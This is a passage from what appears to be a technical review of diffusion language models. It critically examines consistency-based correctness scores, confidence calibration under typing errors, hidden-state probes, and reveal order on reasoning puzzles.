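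| | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 70.5 | 24.4 | 83.2 | 24.8 |
| Majority of 3 | 74.3 | 24.2 | 86.1 | 25.0 |
| Majority of 10 | 79.4 | 28.2 | 88.7 | 27.9 |
| Resampling with BMC | 79.5 | 27.6 | 87.2 | 26.1 |
| Answers generated per question | 3.3 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

Resampling was as accurate as a ten-way vote on GSM8K with a third of the computation, and slightly less accurate on the other three datasets. It raised Dream's accuracy by less than a point on the two mathematics datasets, even though BMC separated Dream's right and wrong answers very well. A score can only choose among the answers the model produces, and Dream's repeated attempts tended to be alike.

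#### Rewarding stable answers

In the third experiment, BMC became part of the reward in reinforcement learning. A wrong final answer earned nothing, and a right one earned

1.5 + α × BMC

where α rose from 0.5 to 1 during training. Compared with a reward for right answers alone, this raised LLaDA's accuracy at an answer length of 512 tokens from 83.5% to 85.8% on GSM8K and from 37.2% to 41.6% on MATH. It did better in 11 of the 12 combinations of benchmark and length. Favouring the more reproducible of the right answers therefore seems to help. Ruan and colleagues gave wrong answers no reward because they didn't want to reinforce chains that are consistent but mistaken, and such chains shouldn't be common if the hypothesis holds strictly.

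### What the two main propositions prove

Ruan and colleagues support the hypothesis with mathematics. Their first main result replaces the six-part comparison with a single quantity, the log-probability of the original tokens at the hidden positions. Averaged over masking levels, this is

score = E[ Σ log p_θ(x^ℓ | z_t) ] + constant

which is the training loss of a masked diffusion model with its sign reversed and the factor 1/t left out. They call it a reweighted ELBO. Without the factor it is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the log-likelihood, though it still measures something similar.

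Even if it measured likelihood perfectly, the proposition would show only that stable texts are probable, not that they are valid.

On its own, this version of the score also had the lowest AUROC on GSM8K of all the parts tested, 0.576, and adding it to the equally weighted mix lowered the mix's AUROC from 0.821 to 0.794. Ruan and colleagues attribute this to noise from unimportant tokens. They also found that BMC is only weakly related to the model's confidence, with rank correlations from 0.30 on GSM8K down to 0.08 on GPQA, and took this as a sign that BMC captures something other than likelihood. They may well be right, but then the link to likelihood can't explain BMC's success.

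#### The contraction assumption

The second result concerns the distance to a valid solution. Represent each text as a vector z, and write T(z) for the average result of hiding part of it and restoring it. Let z* be the valid solution nearest to z. The result assumes that the denoiser leaves valid solutions unchanged, so that T(z*) = z*. It also assumes that restoring brings texts near valid solutions closer together:

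‖T(u) − T(v)‖ ≤ κ × ‖u − v‖, with κ below 1

A map with this property is a contraction. The distance from z to z* is at most the distance from z to T(z) plus the distance from T(z) to z*, and the second of these is at most κ × ‖z − z*‖. Rearranging gives

‖z − z*‖ ≤ ‖z − T(z)‖ / (1 − κ)

So a text that barely changes when restored must be close to a valid solution.

The algebra is right, but the proof assumes that the denoiser contracts towards valid solutions. If the denoiser contracted towards popular mistakes instead, the same algebra would show that a text that barely changes is close to a popular mistake. The proof therefore doesn't show whether stable text is valid, because that depends on which of the two the denoiser contracts towards.

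Suppose texts are points on a line, with a valid solution at 0 and a popular mistake at 1, and each restoration moves a text halfway to the nearer of the two. A text at 0.98 moves to 0.99, a change of 0.01. With κ = 0.5, the formula puts the original text within 0.02 of the valid solution, but it is 0.98 away. The formula fails because the contraction holds around 0 and around 1 separately, but not across the gap between them.

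Ruan and colleagues also write that the denoiser leaves dense regions almost unchanged and that κ is therefore close to 0. But a map that leaves everything almost unchanged has a κ close to 1, which makes the bound too large to be useful. In the appendix they describe the propositions as motivation, not strict guarantees for real models, and that is the better way to read them.

One of their own examples doesn't fit the idea of a pull towards validity. LLaDA answered $268 to a problem about wages, where the right answer was $310. The restored version changed the answer to $278, which is also wrong.

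*Let It Go or Learn to Self-Correct* (2026) gives a broader reason to doubt the assumption. It studies continuous diffusion on grid puzzles, where a program can check validity. The model trains only on noisy versions of valid grids. At low noise these stay close to the valid grids, so training rarely includes anything near a badly invalid one. During generation, however, the model's own predictions can move it close to a badly invalid grid, and on such paths it often failed to propose any valid grid.

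#### Measuring density

Ruan and colleagues also tried to show that stable solutions lie where the model's probability is high. For 8,000 GSM8K solutions, they found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the average of the six comparisons and a measure of density. But this density counts how many other solutions have similar values on the same six comparisons, rather than measuring the model's probability. Most solutions restore well, so their values cluster at the top of the scale, and density rises with the average.

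They then looked for "stable hallucinations", defined as solutions with high density and a low average, and found 18 (0.2%). This search would have missed a wrong answer that the model restores perfectly, because such an answer has a high average.

### Whether the visible tokens give the answer away

With 90% of the tokens hidden, a one-token answer stays visible in 10% of restorations. If the solution states its answer three times, at least one copy stays visible in 27% of restorations (1 − 0.9³). When a copy is visible, the restored text will probably end with the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

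Leaks of this kind should make BMC worse, because they help wrong answers match too. Consistent with this, the AUROC on GSM8K rose from 0.672 with 30% of the tokens hidden to 0.794 with 70% and 0.889 with 90%.

With everything hidden it fell to 0.712, so leaving the last tenth of the tokens visible helps. Ruan and colleagues think that these tokens anchor the original line of reasoning. A simpler possibility is that with nothing visible, the model has to write a whole new solution, and 16 steps are too few to do that well.

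Visible tokens can also help by letting the model recalculate. If a solution contains "18 − 9 = 8" and the "18 − 9" stays visible, the model will usually write 9, and the mismatch reveals the error. This checks only the step from premises to result. The solution to Ben's problem that added where it should have multiplied ("3 + 6 = 9", then "9 − 9 = 0") would pass, since the model can recover each result from its left-hand side.

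Ruan and colleagues didn't test a version that always hides the final answer. Their programming results are the nearest substitute, because a program has no final answer to match. There they compared the structure of the original and restored programs, and the method's advantage almost disappeared. Its AUROC was 0.687 on HumanEval, against 0.683 for the model's own rating, and 0.662 on MBPP, against 0.651 for self-consistency. On GSM8K, the final-answer match alone had an AUROC of 0.819, nearly as high as that of all six parts weighted equally. Most of the signal seems to come from whether the model reaches the same answer twice.

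#### Keeping only the beginning

Hiding the end of a solution and keeping the beginning avoids most of the leak. In *Prefix-Denoising Consistency*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) kept the first 10%, 50% or 90% of a finished answer, had the model rewrite the rest, and took a majority vote over the three new answers. They also counted how often the first answer came back. The table shows the results with half of the answer kept and up to 256 tokens. Each cell lists the percentage of right answers that came back, then the percentage of wrong answers that came back unchanged. SVAMP is a set of short arithmetic problems, and CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test.

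| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | SVAMP | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream, without blocks | 99.3 / 84.4 | 93.5 / 73.0 | 99.2 / 68.4 | 95.9 / 87.6 |
| LLaDA, without blocks | 95.0 / 28.3 | 82.6 / 44.8 | 95.6 / 38.6 | 97.7 / 88.0 |
| LLaDA, blocks of 32 tokens | 99.4 / 87.8 | 96.6 / 77.7 | 100.0 / 84.2 | 97.3 / 88.6 |

Right answers are more reproducible than wrong ones in every cell, which supports the weaker half of the hypothesis. But the gap is large only for LLaDA without blocks, which solved 60.7% of GSM8K. With blocks, it solved 74.9% and reproduced its wrong answers 87.8% of the time.

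The vote helps most in the same weak setting, without blocks, where it raised LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K from 60.7% to 65.9%. With blocks and 512 tokens, accuracy rose from 81.8% to 82.5% on GSM8K and fell from 43.2% to 42.3% on MATH-500. Voting over four independent answers helped less, because these models run at a low temperature and produce nearly the same text each time.

Ichihara and colleagues give an example of an error the method repairs. A figure skater faces north and spins 2,250 degrees to the right. Dream's plan to subtract full turns was correct, but it got a remainder of 150 degrees and answered "south". When it wrote the second half again, it got 2,250 − 6 × 360 = 90 degrees and answered "east". If the mistake had been in the first half, which the program kept, the new ending would have been built on it.

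### Answers that change during denoising

A masked diffusion model predicts every blank at every step, so a program can read a provisional answer long before the text is finished. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) found in *Time Is a Feature* that these provisional answers are sometimes right when the final one is wrong. They call this temporal oscillation. In one problem, LLaDA had the right answer, 25, at step 55 of 64 but ended with 2. On GSM8K, with answers of 128 tokens, its final answer was right 68.5% of the time, but the right answer appeared at some step in 80.5% of cases. The second figure is generous because the model gets up to 64 guesses at each problem.

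Wang and colleagues used the provisional answers in a vote that gives later steps more weight. This adds almost no computation, because the predictions already exist. At its best setting, the vote raised LLaDA's accuracy by 1.5 points on average. Weighting all steps equally often lowered accuracy, because early predictions are poor. When Ichihara and colleagues tried the same voting in 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the average change in each was between −0.30 and +0.55 points. Voting can do little to correct a single run that has settled on a wrong line of reasoning.

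The provisional answers also give a measure of instability. The program groups them by meaning and computes the entropy

−Σ P(answer) × log P(answer)

where P(answer) is the weight of the steps that gave that answer. If three quarters of the weight is on 9 and one quarter on 12, the entropy is 0.56, and if every step gives 9 it is zero. Right final answers had a lower entropy on average on all four benchmarks.

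Wang and colleagues then rewarded low entropy in reinforcement learning, without using the correct answers. On Countdown, accuracy rose from 21.5% to 38.6% with 128 tokens and from 19.9% to 53.5% with 256. Rewarding correct answers instead gave 34.8% and 35.5%. On GSM8K, the entropy reward added 2.0 points at 128 tokens and 0.1 at the longer lengths. They tested each model every 100 training steps and reported the best result, which somewhat inflates all of these numbers.

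The Countdown result is the most striking in this line of work because the reward contained no information about which answers were right, so it can only have strengthened tendencies the model already had. On Sudoku, where fewer than 5% of the provisional answers were right, training with the same reward changed accuracy at the three lengths from 12.2%, 6.7% and 5.5% to 15.2%, 9.4% and 3.3%. Rewarding right answers raised it to 23.2%, 17.8% and 12.7%.

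A combined reward did best on Sudoku. With c for consistency, from 0 to 1, it was

(1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + c / √(c² + (1 − c)²)

Under this rule, a wrong answer that never changed scores 1, the same as a right answer with no consistency. Ruan and colleagues avoid this problem by giving wrong answers a score of 0.

#### Which model to trust

*Who Should Lead Decoding Now?* (2026) measures the stability of the answer by counting how often the model's top prediction for the hidden answer tokens changes while it fills in its reasoning. The model had to finish the reasoning before filling in the answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, LLaDA 1.5 changed its prediction 1.8 times on average when its final answer was right and 4.3 times when it was wrong. On GSM8K, which has longer answers, the counts were 32 and 51. This agrees with *Diffusion Language Models Know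 the Answer Before Decoding* (2025), which reports that right answers often become the top prediction well before decoding ends.

The same study uses the counts to combine two models. At regular intervals, the half-finished text with fewer changes replaces the other, and both models continue from it. On GSM8K the pair got 83.5% right, compared with 78.8% for LLaDA 1.5 alone and 78.4% for Dream alone. On MATH-500 it got 48.6%, hardly more than Dream's 48.0%.

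A simpler version let both models finish and then chose the answer that had changed less. On MATH-500 this scored 43.0%, five points below using Dream every time. LLaDA 1.5 got only 37.4% of the problems right, and its wrong answers were often chosen over Dream's right ones because they had changed less.

### Wrong answers that restore themselves

The rates at which answers come back can be turned into the chance that a stable answer is right. Take LLaDA with blocks on GSM8K. It gets 74.9% of the problems right, and 99.4% of those answers come back. If all the others contain a wrong answer, 87.8% of those come back too. So

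P(right | came back) = (0.749 × 0.994) / (0.749 × 0.994 + 0.251 × 0.878) ≈ 0.77

If the answer comes back, the chance that it is right rises from 75% to 77%. If it doesn't, the chance drops to about 13%. For Dream, the chance is 80% before the test, 83% if the answer comes back and 15% if it doesn't. An unstable answer is therefore probably wrong, but a stable one is only slightly more likely to be right than an untested one. The evidence that errors drift is much stronger than the evidence that text that doesn't drift is valid.

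*From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measures how concentrated a model's answers are within a single run and across 20 runs. Higher concentration on either measure is linked to correct answers, and a 0.1 rise in agreement across runs is associated with 1.39 times the odds of being correct. But in 78 cases the answer was wrong even though concentration was at least 90% on both measures. These stable errors made up 4.9% of the sample and 13.4% of all errors, and the 20 runs were unanimous in all but one case.

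On twelve questions, two or more models failed this way. The models may have learned the same common mistake from similar training data, or the answer key may be wrong. Either way, running a model again wouldn't reveal the problem.

Other language models make such errors too. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if it appears in all 15 random samples and in the model's top-token answer. Diffusion models can also produce these errors in another way, because later tokens can adapt to an early mistake until the whole text agrees with it. *OSCAR* (2026) tries to catch the mistake before then. It generates several answers in different random orders, finds the positions where they disagree, and hides those positions again. The model then refills them using retrieved documents, which supply information that restoring alone can't provide.

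### Right answers with invalid steps

All the AUROC figures, accuracies and return rates above concern final answers or working programs. Ruan and colleagues offer the only evidence about reasoning steps, in the form of four GSM8K solutions that reached the right answer with scores between 0.38 and 0.57:

- One contained the line "5 − 12 = 5/3 = 2".
- One calculated the price of a single contact lens when the problem asked for the price of a pair, and the number happened to match.
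- One jumped to "180 toys" without writing out 400 − 20 − 200.
- One changed 96 potatoes to 99 and then back to 96.

The model's average confidence on solutions of this kind was 0.82, so BMC detected something that confidence did not. But these are only four chosen examples, and the third isn't invalid, since 400 − 20 − 200 is 180 and the solution only leaves out a line. Ruan and colleagues define a "spurious success" as a right answer with a low BMC score, so their definition assumes that the score detects bad reasoning. A proper test would have people mark the steps of a random sample of solutions without knowing the scores, then compare their marks with the scores.

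The scoring method gives reason for caution because the two strongest parts of the score can be high even when the denoiser replaces an invalid step with a valid one. Suppose LLaDA writes the solution to Ben's problem that contains "giving marbles away leaves half of them", and the restoration replaces that line with "he gives away 9". Five of the original's six numbers (3, 6, 18, 18, 2 and 9) reappear and the final answer is the same, so those two parts are 0.83 and 1.

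A better detector of invalid reasoning wouldn't rank higher on the benchmark tests either. Every right answer counts as a success, so a score that flagged solutions with right answers but nonsense in the middle steps would have a lower AUROC than one that didn't flag them.

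## What confidence and hidden states say about correctness

Testing whether the model restores the same answer takes extra runs. Two other kinds of evidence already exist when the answer is finished. One is the probabilities that the denoiser gave the tokens as the program committed them. The other is the hidden states, the vectors that the network computes for every position at each layer.

### Computing a confidence score

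The usual score is a geometric mean. If κ_i is the probability of the token at position i at the step where the program committed it, and the answer has n tokens, then

confidence = (κ₁ × κ₂ × … × κ_n)^(1/n)

In the earlier example, a program wrote "18 − 9 = 9 left" and committed the six tokens at probabilities of 0.90, 0.81, 0.88, 0.93, 0.99 and 0.85. Their product is 0.50, and the confidence is the sixth root of that product, 0.89. As in perplexity, taking the root corrects for length.

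Confidence decoding inflates this score because it records each token's probability when it is the highest among the remaining blanks. The 9 in position 5 had a probability of 0.55 at the first step, but the program recorded it at 0.99. Scoring all six top tokens at the first step would have given 0.71. Some of that rise reflects useful new context, but some can come from selection alone. Suppose ten tokens each have an 80% chance of being right, and the denoiser's confidence in each varies randomly between 0.70 and 0.90 at every step. A program that always commits the most confident blank will record an average of about 0.86.

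A second problem, which also affects autoregressive models, is that each probability depends on the tokens the model has already generated. The 0.99 is the probability of 9 after "18 − 9 =", and it doesn't measure whether 18 − 9 is the right calculation for the question.

*Efficient Self-Evaluation for Diffusion Language Models via Sequence Regeneration* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores a finished answer by the probability that the model would regenerate every token with the full text as context. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) compares dozens of scores on four diffusion models. Its measure is 0 if discarding the least confident answers works no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 if the wrong answers are always discarded first. On GSM8K with LLaDA 1.5, commit-time confidence got 0.30, the number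 of denoising steps got 0.29, and a perplexity computed as if the model were autoregressive got 0.04. An estimate of the likelihood bound got 0.23 for whole answers but −0.02 per token, so its usefulness on this benchmark probably came from the length of the answers.

### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score can be useful if it matches the actual rate of correct answers, which is calibration, or if it ranks correct answers above wrong ones, which AUROC measures. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size.

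Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right. A score that gives every answer 0.60 has an ECE of zero, but it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. A score that gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one has a perfect AUROC of 1, but its ECE is 0.386, the gap between its average of 0.986 and the accuracy of 0.60.

Temperature scaling corrects the first kind of error. In its usual form for a single score c, it divides the log-odds by a number T chosen on answers already known to be right or wrong:

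log-odds = ln( c / (1 − c) )

With T = 8, a confidence of 0.988 becomes 0.63 and one of 0.982 becomes 0.62. The scores are now much lower, but their order is the same, so the AUROC can't change.

### Confidence under typing errors

*Unsure but Certain* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) tests how typing errors in a prompt affect confidence. The researchers gave LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B questions both clean and with swapped characters, mistyped keys, extra characters or missing words. Their main test used 400 GSM8K problems with swapped characters. The table shows LLaDA's results, scored on final answers.

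| | Clean prompts | Prompts with swapped characters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 56.0% | 37.3% |
| Average confidence | 0.988 | 0.982 |
| ECE | 0.428 | 0.610 |
| AUROC | 0.666 | 0.575 |

Accuracy fell by a third while confidence barely changed. On the noisy prompts, average confidence was only 0.0022 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Because nearly all the confidence scores are at the top of the scale, the expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between average confidence and accuracy (0.988 − 0.560 = 0.428).

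Temperature scaling cut the ECE on noisy prompts from 0.610 to 0.133 and left the AUROC at 0.575. The best T was the largest value Yadav and colleagues allowed, which moved the scores almost all the way to 0.5. The formula above can't lower a score from above 0.5 to below it, which would explain why the remaining error is close to the gap between 0.5 and the accuracy of 0.37. On clean prompts, where accuracy was above 0.5, scaling reduced the ECE to 0.015.

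The selection effect of confidence decoding may not explain the drop in AUROC. Yadav and colleagues argue that it can't, because they used the same decoding procedure for clean and noisy prompts, but that procedure could lose more information on some prompts than on others. But scoring each answer by its least confident token gave an AUROC of 0.573, so averaging the probabilities was not obscuring a better signal.

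#### Consistency instead of correctness

Li, Liu and Zhang (2026) offer an explanation in *The Confidence Paradox*, a study of diffusion models on mathematics problems. As Yadav and colleagues summarise it, the models' raw confidence is badly calibrated but ranks answers fairly well, and it measures an answer's internal consistency more than its correctness. That study uses a different score, which Jiang and Park (2026) describe in *Bayesian Entropy-Based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* as the ordinary average of the token probabilities from one run on the finished text. A model that checks each token against a complete text will naturally favour texts whose parts agree.

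Yadav and colleagues extend this idea to typing errors. If a prompt is garbled, the model may interpret it as some coherent problem and solve that one consistently. For example, if a typo changes the number of marbles Ben gives away from 12 to 21, a solution that uses 21 can be flawless and still give the wrong answer to the original problem.

The swaps altered at least one number in 54% of the prompts, although the paper's list of limitations describes the noise as leaving numbers intact. Some of the "wrong" answers may therefore have been right for the question the model received. These changes don't explain the low AUROC, however, because it was even lower (0.550) on prompts whose numbers stayed the same.

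Yadav and colleagues tested this explanation by having LLaDA rewrite each garbled problem it got wrong as a clean one and solve it again. The second attempt gave the right answer 23% of the time and repeated the original mistake 27% of the time. If LLaDA had settled on one coherent misreading, it should have repeated the mistake more often. But rewriting also introduces errors, so the test is inconclusive.

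Another test used real misspellings that left every number in the prompts unchanged. AUROC fell from 0.666 to 0.633, a much smaller drop. Accuracy was 76.5%, higher than the 56.0% for clean prompts in the main test, so the two tests probably used different settings.

### Comparison with autoregressive models

Under typing errors, LLaDA had a confidence above 0.95 on 99.2% of its wrong answers, compared with 2.2% for the autoregressive LLaMA 3 8B. Yadav and colleagues show that this difference is mostly due to the scale of the confidence scores. Temperature scaling reduced LLaDA's figure to 0.4% without changing how its answers ranked by confidence.

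The AUROC is a fairer comparison, and it gives a less clear result:

| | Clean prompts | Prompts with swapped characters |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B (diffusion) | 0.666 | 0.575 |
| Dream 7B (diffusion) | 0.565 | 0.540 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (autoregressive) | 0.741 | 0.628 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (autoregressive) | 0.624 | 0.612 |

On noisy prompts, both autoregressive models ranked their answers better than both diffusion models did, but only the difference between LLaMA 3 and Dream was statistically significant. On clean text, the order was mixed because LLaDA did better than Qwen2.5.

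Yadav and colleagues' numbers don't support their conclusion that diffusion confidence loses more of its ranking ability under noise than autoregressive confidence does. The autoregressive model LLaMA 3 lost 0.113 in ranking score, more than any other model, and the diffusion model LLaDA lost 0.091. On average, the diffusion models scored 0.068 below the autoregressive models on clean prompts and 0.063 below them on noisy ones. The results suggest that these two diffusion models rank their answers somewhat worse than these two autoregressive models, with or without typing errors. The scores also aren't strictly comparable, because only the diffusion samplers use confidence to choose which position to fill.

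### Bayesian reordering

Temperature scaling adjusts the score after the text is finished. Jiang and Park instead change the probabilities that the program uses while it writes. A trained network has a single set of weights, but slightly different weights might fit the training data almost as well. If a prediction changes when the weights change a little, it is less reliable than its probability suggests. Their method, BAYESER, works like this:

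1. Use training data to estimate how far small additions to the weights of the last few layers can vary without much effect on the predictions. The released model stays at the centre of this range.
2. Draw several versions of the weights from the range.
3. At each denoising step, run all the versions and average their probabilities at every blank.
4. Fill the blanks where the averaged probabilities have the lowest entropy. The number of blanks to fill depends on how many exceed a confidence threshold.

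The table compares BAYESER on Dream with an ordinary confidence threshold and with a simpler method that ranks the blanks by the entropy of the unmodified network. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers or working programs, then the ECE. The last column is for the best-calibrated version of BAYESER reported, so the comparison slightly favors it.

| | Confidence threshold | Plain entropy | BAYESER |
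|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.2 / 0.100 | 78.2 / 0.071 | 76.9 / 0.065 |
| MBPP | 57.6 / 0.292 | 57.0 / 0.290 | 56.7 / 0.163 |
| HumanEval | 54.9 / 0.309 | 57.3 / 0.273 | 55.1 / 0.202 |
| Countdown | 18.9 / 0.665 | 23.9 / 0.601 | 27.8 / 0.257 |

BAYESER improved calibration on all four benchmarks, with large gains on programs and Countdown. On GSM8K, most of the gain came from ranking by entropy, which takes no extra runs. On MATH-500, its ECE was still high at 0.427, compared with 0.455 for the threshold. The extra runs also made evaluation slower. HumanEval took 17 to 53 minutes, depending on the settings, compared with 13 for the threshold.

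Jiang and Park don't report AUROC, so it isn't clear whether the new scores rank answers any better. They do report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), where lower is better. On MBPP it was 0.256 for the best-calibrated version. Giving every program the same confidence, equal to the model's success rate of 0.567, would have scored

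0.567 × (1 − 0.567) = 0.245

which is better. The same is true on HumanEval and Countdown, and only on GSM8K did BAYESER's score beat a constant. They also warn that a low ECE does not mean that each sentence of the reasoning is correct, because the outcome it measures is the final result.

### Reading the hidden states

Information that doesn't reach the output probabilities may still be present inside the network. To look for it, Yadav and colleagues averaged LLaDA's hidden states over the tokens of each answer at one of the middle or late layers. Without changing LLaDA, they trained a linear classifier to predict from this average whether the answer was right. They used 200 problems with known answers for training and 400 others for testing. The table gives the AUROC on the GSM8K prompts with swapped characters.

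| Score | Extra answers to generate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, with or without temperature scaling | 0 | 0.575 |
| Detector of typing errors | 0 | 0.533 |
| Classifier on hidden states | 0 | 0.665 |
| Agreement with one extra answer | 1 | 0.711 |
| Classifier and one extra answer | 1 | 0.754 |
| Agreement with ten extra answers | 10 | 0.842 |

The detector in the second row is another classifier on the hidden states, trained to tell garbled prompts from clean ones, which it did almost perfectly (AUROC above 0.98). Its score was also the best calibrated in the test, with an ECE of 0.012, but it was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones because every prompt in the test was garbled.

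The classifier ranked answers about as well as confidence had on clean prompts. Generating just one more answer worked better, and Yadav and colleagues don't recommend the classifier when extra runs are feasible. They present it as evidence that the frozen network contains information about correctness that its confidence doesn't reflect.

However, the classifier helped on only five of eleven benchmarks, and on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense pronoun resolution, it lowered the AUROC by 0.070. Across four repeats of the GSM8K test, each with a different random set of typing errors, the average gain was 0.073, but one repeat showed a loss of 0.037 and the average was not statistically significant. A classifier trained on GSM8K added only 0.021 on ARC-Challenge, while one trained on ARC-Challenge added 0.105. The classifier also needs labelled answers, often more than it takes to fit a single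 temperature.

On ordinary prompts, hidden states may predict correctness only slightly better than a good confidence score. When Vazhentsev and colleagues compared the two on GSM8K with LLaDA 1.5, a classifier trained on hidden states scored 0.31 and commit-time confidence scored 0.30.

### When the signal appears

A diffusion model has hidden states for the whole answer from the first step, when every position is still blank. In *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, Chiu and Liu (2026) trained a linear classifier on these states at each of seven points during 128 denoising steps in LLaDA and Dream, to predict whether the finished answer would be right. On GSM8K, the AUROC rose from about 0.67–0.71 at the first step to 0.78–0.82 at the last. Classifiers trained on shuffled labels scored 0.53–0.58.

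Before a diffusion model has filled in any of its answer, its hidden states can predict whether the answer will be right with an AUROC of 0.7, but this mostly reflects how hard the question is. At that point the hidden states can depend only on the prompt, and a model is more likely to get a seven-step problem wrong than a two-step one. Chiu and Liu checked this with Qwen2.5, which did not write the answers. A classifier on its hidden state at the last token of the prompt predicted whether the diffusion models would be right with an AUROC of 0.69. They also tried using the early signal to choose among five random seeds for the same prompt, on a task of writing structured data, and the gain was zero.

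Question difficulty also explains part of the result for typing errors. Yadav and colleagues' classifier reached 0.720 when trained on clean and noisy prompts together, compared with 0.575 for confidence alone. A version that used only the prompt's hidden states reached 0.647, so about half of the gain was available before the model had written anything.

The rise during denoising needs its own checks, because wrong answers might simply be longer or have a different format. Chiu and Liu ran several on GSM8K:

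| AUROC on GSM8K | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, best step | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Hidden states, right and wrong answers matched for length | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Token probabilities only | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Length and format of the finished text only | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Length accounts for a few points, more for LLaDA than for Dream. The hidden states predicted correctness better than the probabilities did, which matches the results for typing errors.

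Chiu and Liu describe the gain from denoising, 0.08 to 0.11 on mathematics, programming and science questions, as unique to diffusion models, but their experiment doesn't show that. By the last step the classifier has access to nearly the whole answer, whereas for the autoregressive model they used only the prompt. A fair comparison would also give the classifier the autoregressive model's finished answer, or several attempts at the problem. They acknowledge that they didn't test autoregressive models that make several passes, and that the gain could come from repeated refinement of any kind. Results from Yadav and colleagues suggest that it could, since their classifier raised LLaMA 3's AUROC on noisy prompts from 0.628 to 0.721 using the hidden states of finished answers.

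### Information in the network and the probability it assigns

These results are possible because the training loss rewards only accurate token probabilities. Representing how complicated the problem is, and whether the text so far resembles a typical correct solution, helps the network predict the next token. But the loss doesn't require the network to combine that information into a probability that the final answer is right. Better ways of calculating the text's probability help only a little. Exact likelihoods were also a weak guide to right answers on multiple-choice questions, and so was the evenness of the confidence from step to step. Extra computation is a better guide, whether the model uses it to write ten more answers or to restore the first one, as in the method of Ruan and colleagues.

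The model may also choose its answer without using the information that the classifiers find. Yadav and colleagues tested this by pushing LLaDA's hidden states, during generation, in the direction that the classifier associates with right answers. The classifier's score moved by exactly the intended amount, but the accuracy of the new answers did not change. In a related test with a fixed answer, the same push made LLaDA's own answer slightly less probable, by about the same amount whether that answer was right or wrong.

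The claim that the network contains information about correctness therefore means only that a classifier trained on a few hundred marked answers can predict the marks on similar questions better than chance. In both studies, the marks depend on whether the final answer is right, the program passes or the output has the expected format, so the classifier is not trained to distinguish a valid solution from one that reaches the right answer by invalid steps.

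## Reveal order and the logical order of a problem

A good Sudoku player starts with the cells that allow only one digit and uses them to work out the others. A masked diffusion model can do the same only if its unmasking policy picks an order that suits the problem. Confidence decoding first reveals the tokens to which the denoiser assigns the highest confidence, and this order may not match the order in which the results depend on one another.

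### The case for free order

Ye, Gao and colleagues (2024) made an early case for diffusion in *Beyond Autoregression*, using Countdown and Sudoku. They generated 500,000 Countdown problems and trained several kinds of model on them. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

| | Parameters | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, trained from scratch | 85 million | 95.9 | 45.8 | 5.1 |
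| LLaMA (autoregressive), fine-tuned | 13 billion | 96.5 | 51.1 | 7.4 |
| Masked diffusion, Austin and colleagues' method | 85 million | 99.4 | 83.1 | 27.6 |
| Masked diffusion, more weight on hard tokens | 6 million | 98.1 | 52.0 | 27.0 |
| Masked diffusion, more weight on hard tokens | 85 million | 99.5 | 91.5 | 46.6 |

A Countdown solution is a chain of calculations, so Ye and colleagues could see where a chain went wrong. On problems with four numbers, the autoregressive model miscalculated the first line 0.2% of the time, the second 7.2% and the last 48.9%. In one example, it had to make 87 from 16, 4, 40 and 51. It wrote 51 − 40 = 11, then 16 × 4 = 64, then 11 + 64 = 87. The first two lines are correct, but 11 and 64 can't make 87, and the model wrote the target anyway. Ye and colleagues call this a "regretful compromise". A script that checked only the last number would have marked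 the solution as correct.

Reveal order explains only part of diffusion's lead. With a single denoising step, the model fills every blank at once, so there is no order, yet it still solved 75% of the four-number problems. Ye and colleagues attribute the lead mainly to training. An autoregressive model always has to predict a hard token from the text to its left, while a diffusion model learns to predict the same token from many different sets of visible tokens, some of which make it easy. Order also helped, as accuracy rose from 85.6% to 91.5% when the model filled in its most confident tokens first instead of random ones.

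On Sudoku, a diffusion model with 6 million parameters solved all 1,000 test puzzles after training on 100,000. The best autoregressive model trained from scratch solved 20.7%, and the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA solved 32.9%.

#### Autoregressive models with a better order

Those autoregressive models had to write the grid row by row. A month earlier, in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) had shown that an autoregressive model can solve Sudoku if it learns from solutions in a suitable order. Their model wrote the position of each cell as well as its digit, so it could choose which cell to fill next. They used 1.9 million puzzles that a program could solve with seven standard human strategies.

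A model that filled the cells from top left to bottom right solved 7.2% of the puzzles. A model trained on the order in which the solver filled the cells solved 87.18%, and keeping the five most promising partial solutions at each step raised this to 94.21%. When the solver chose each cell for the trained model, 99.02% of the model's digits were right, so choosing the next cell was harder for the model than working out its digit.

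### Planning the order

In *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025) then tested whether a masked diffusion model can find a good order without a solver's help. They used the same Sudoku data and added a harder test set of puzzles that the seven strategies can't finish. They also tested the models on Zebra puzzles, which involve using clues to match people with houses, drinks and so on. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved. The diffusion models had 6 million parameters for Sudoku and 19 million for Zebra puzzles, compared with 42 million for the autoregressive models.

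| | Sudoku | Hard Sudoku | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, fixed order | 9.73 | not reported | 80.31 |
| Autoregressive, trained on solver's order | 87.18 | 32.57 | 91.17 |
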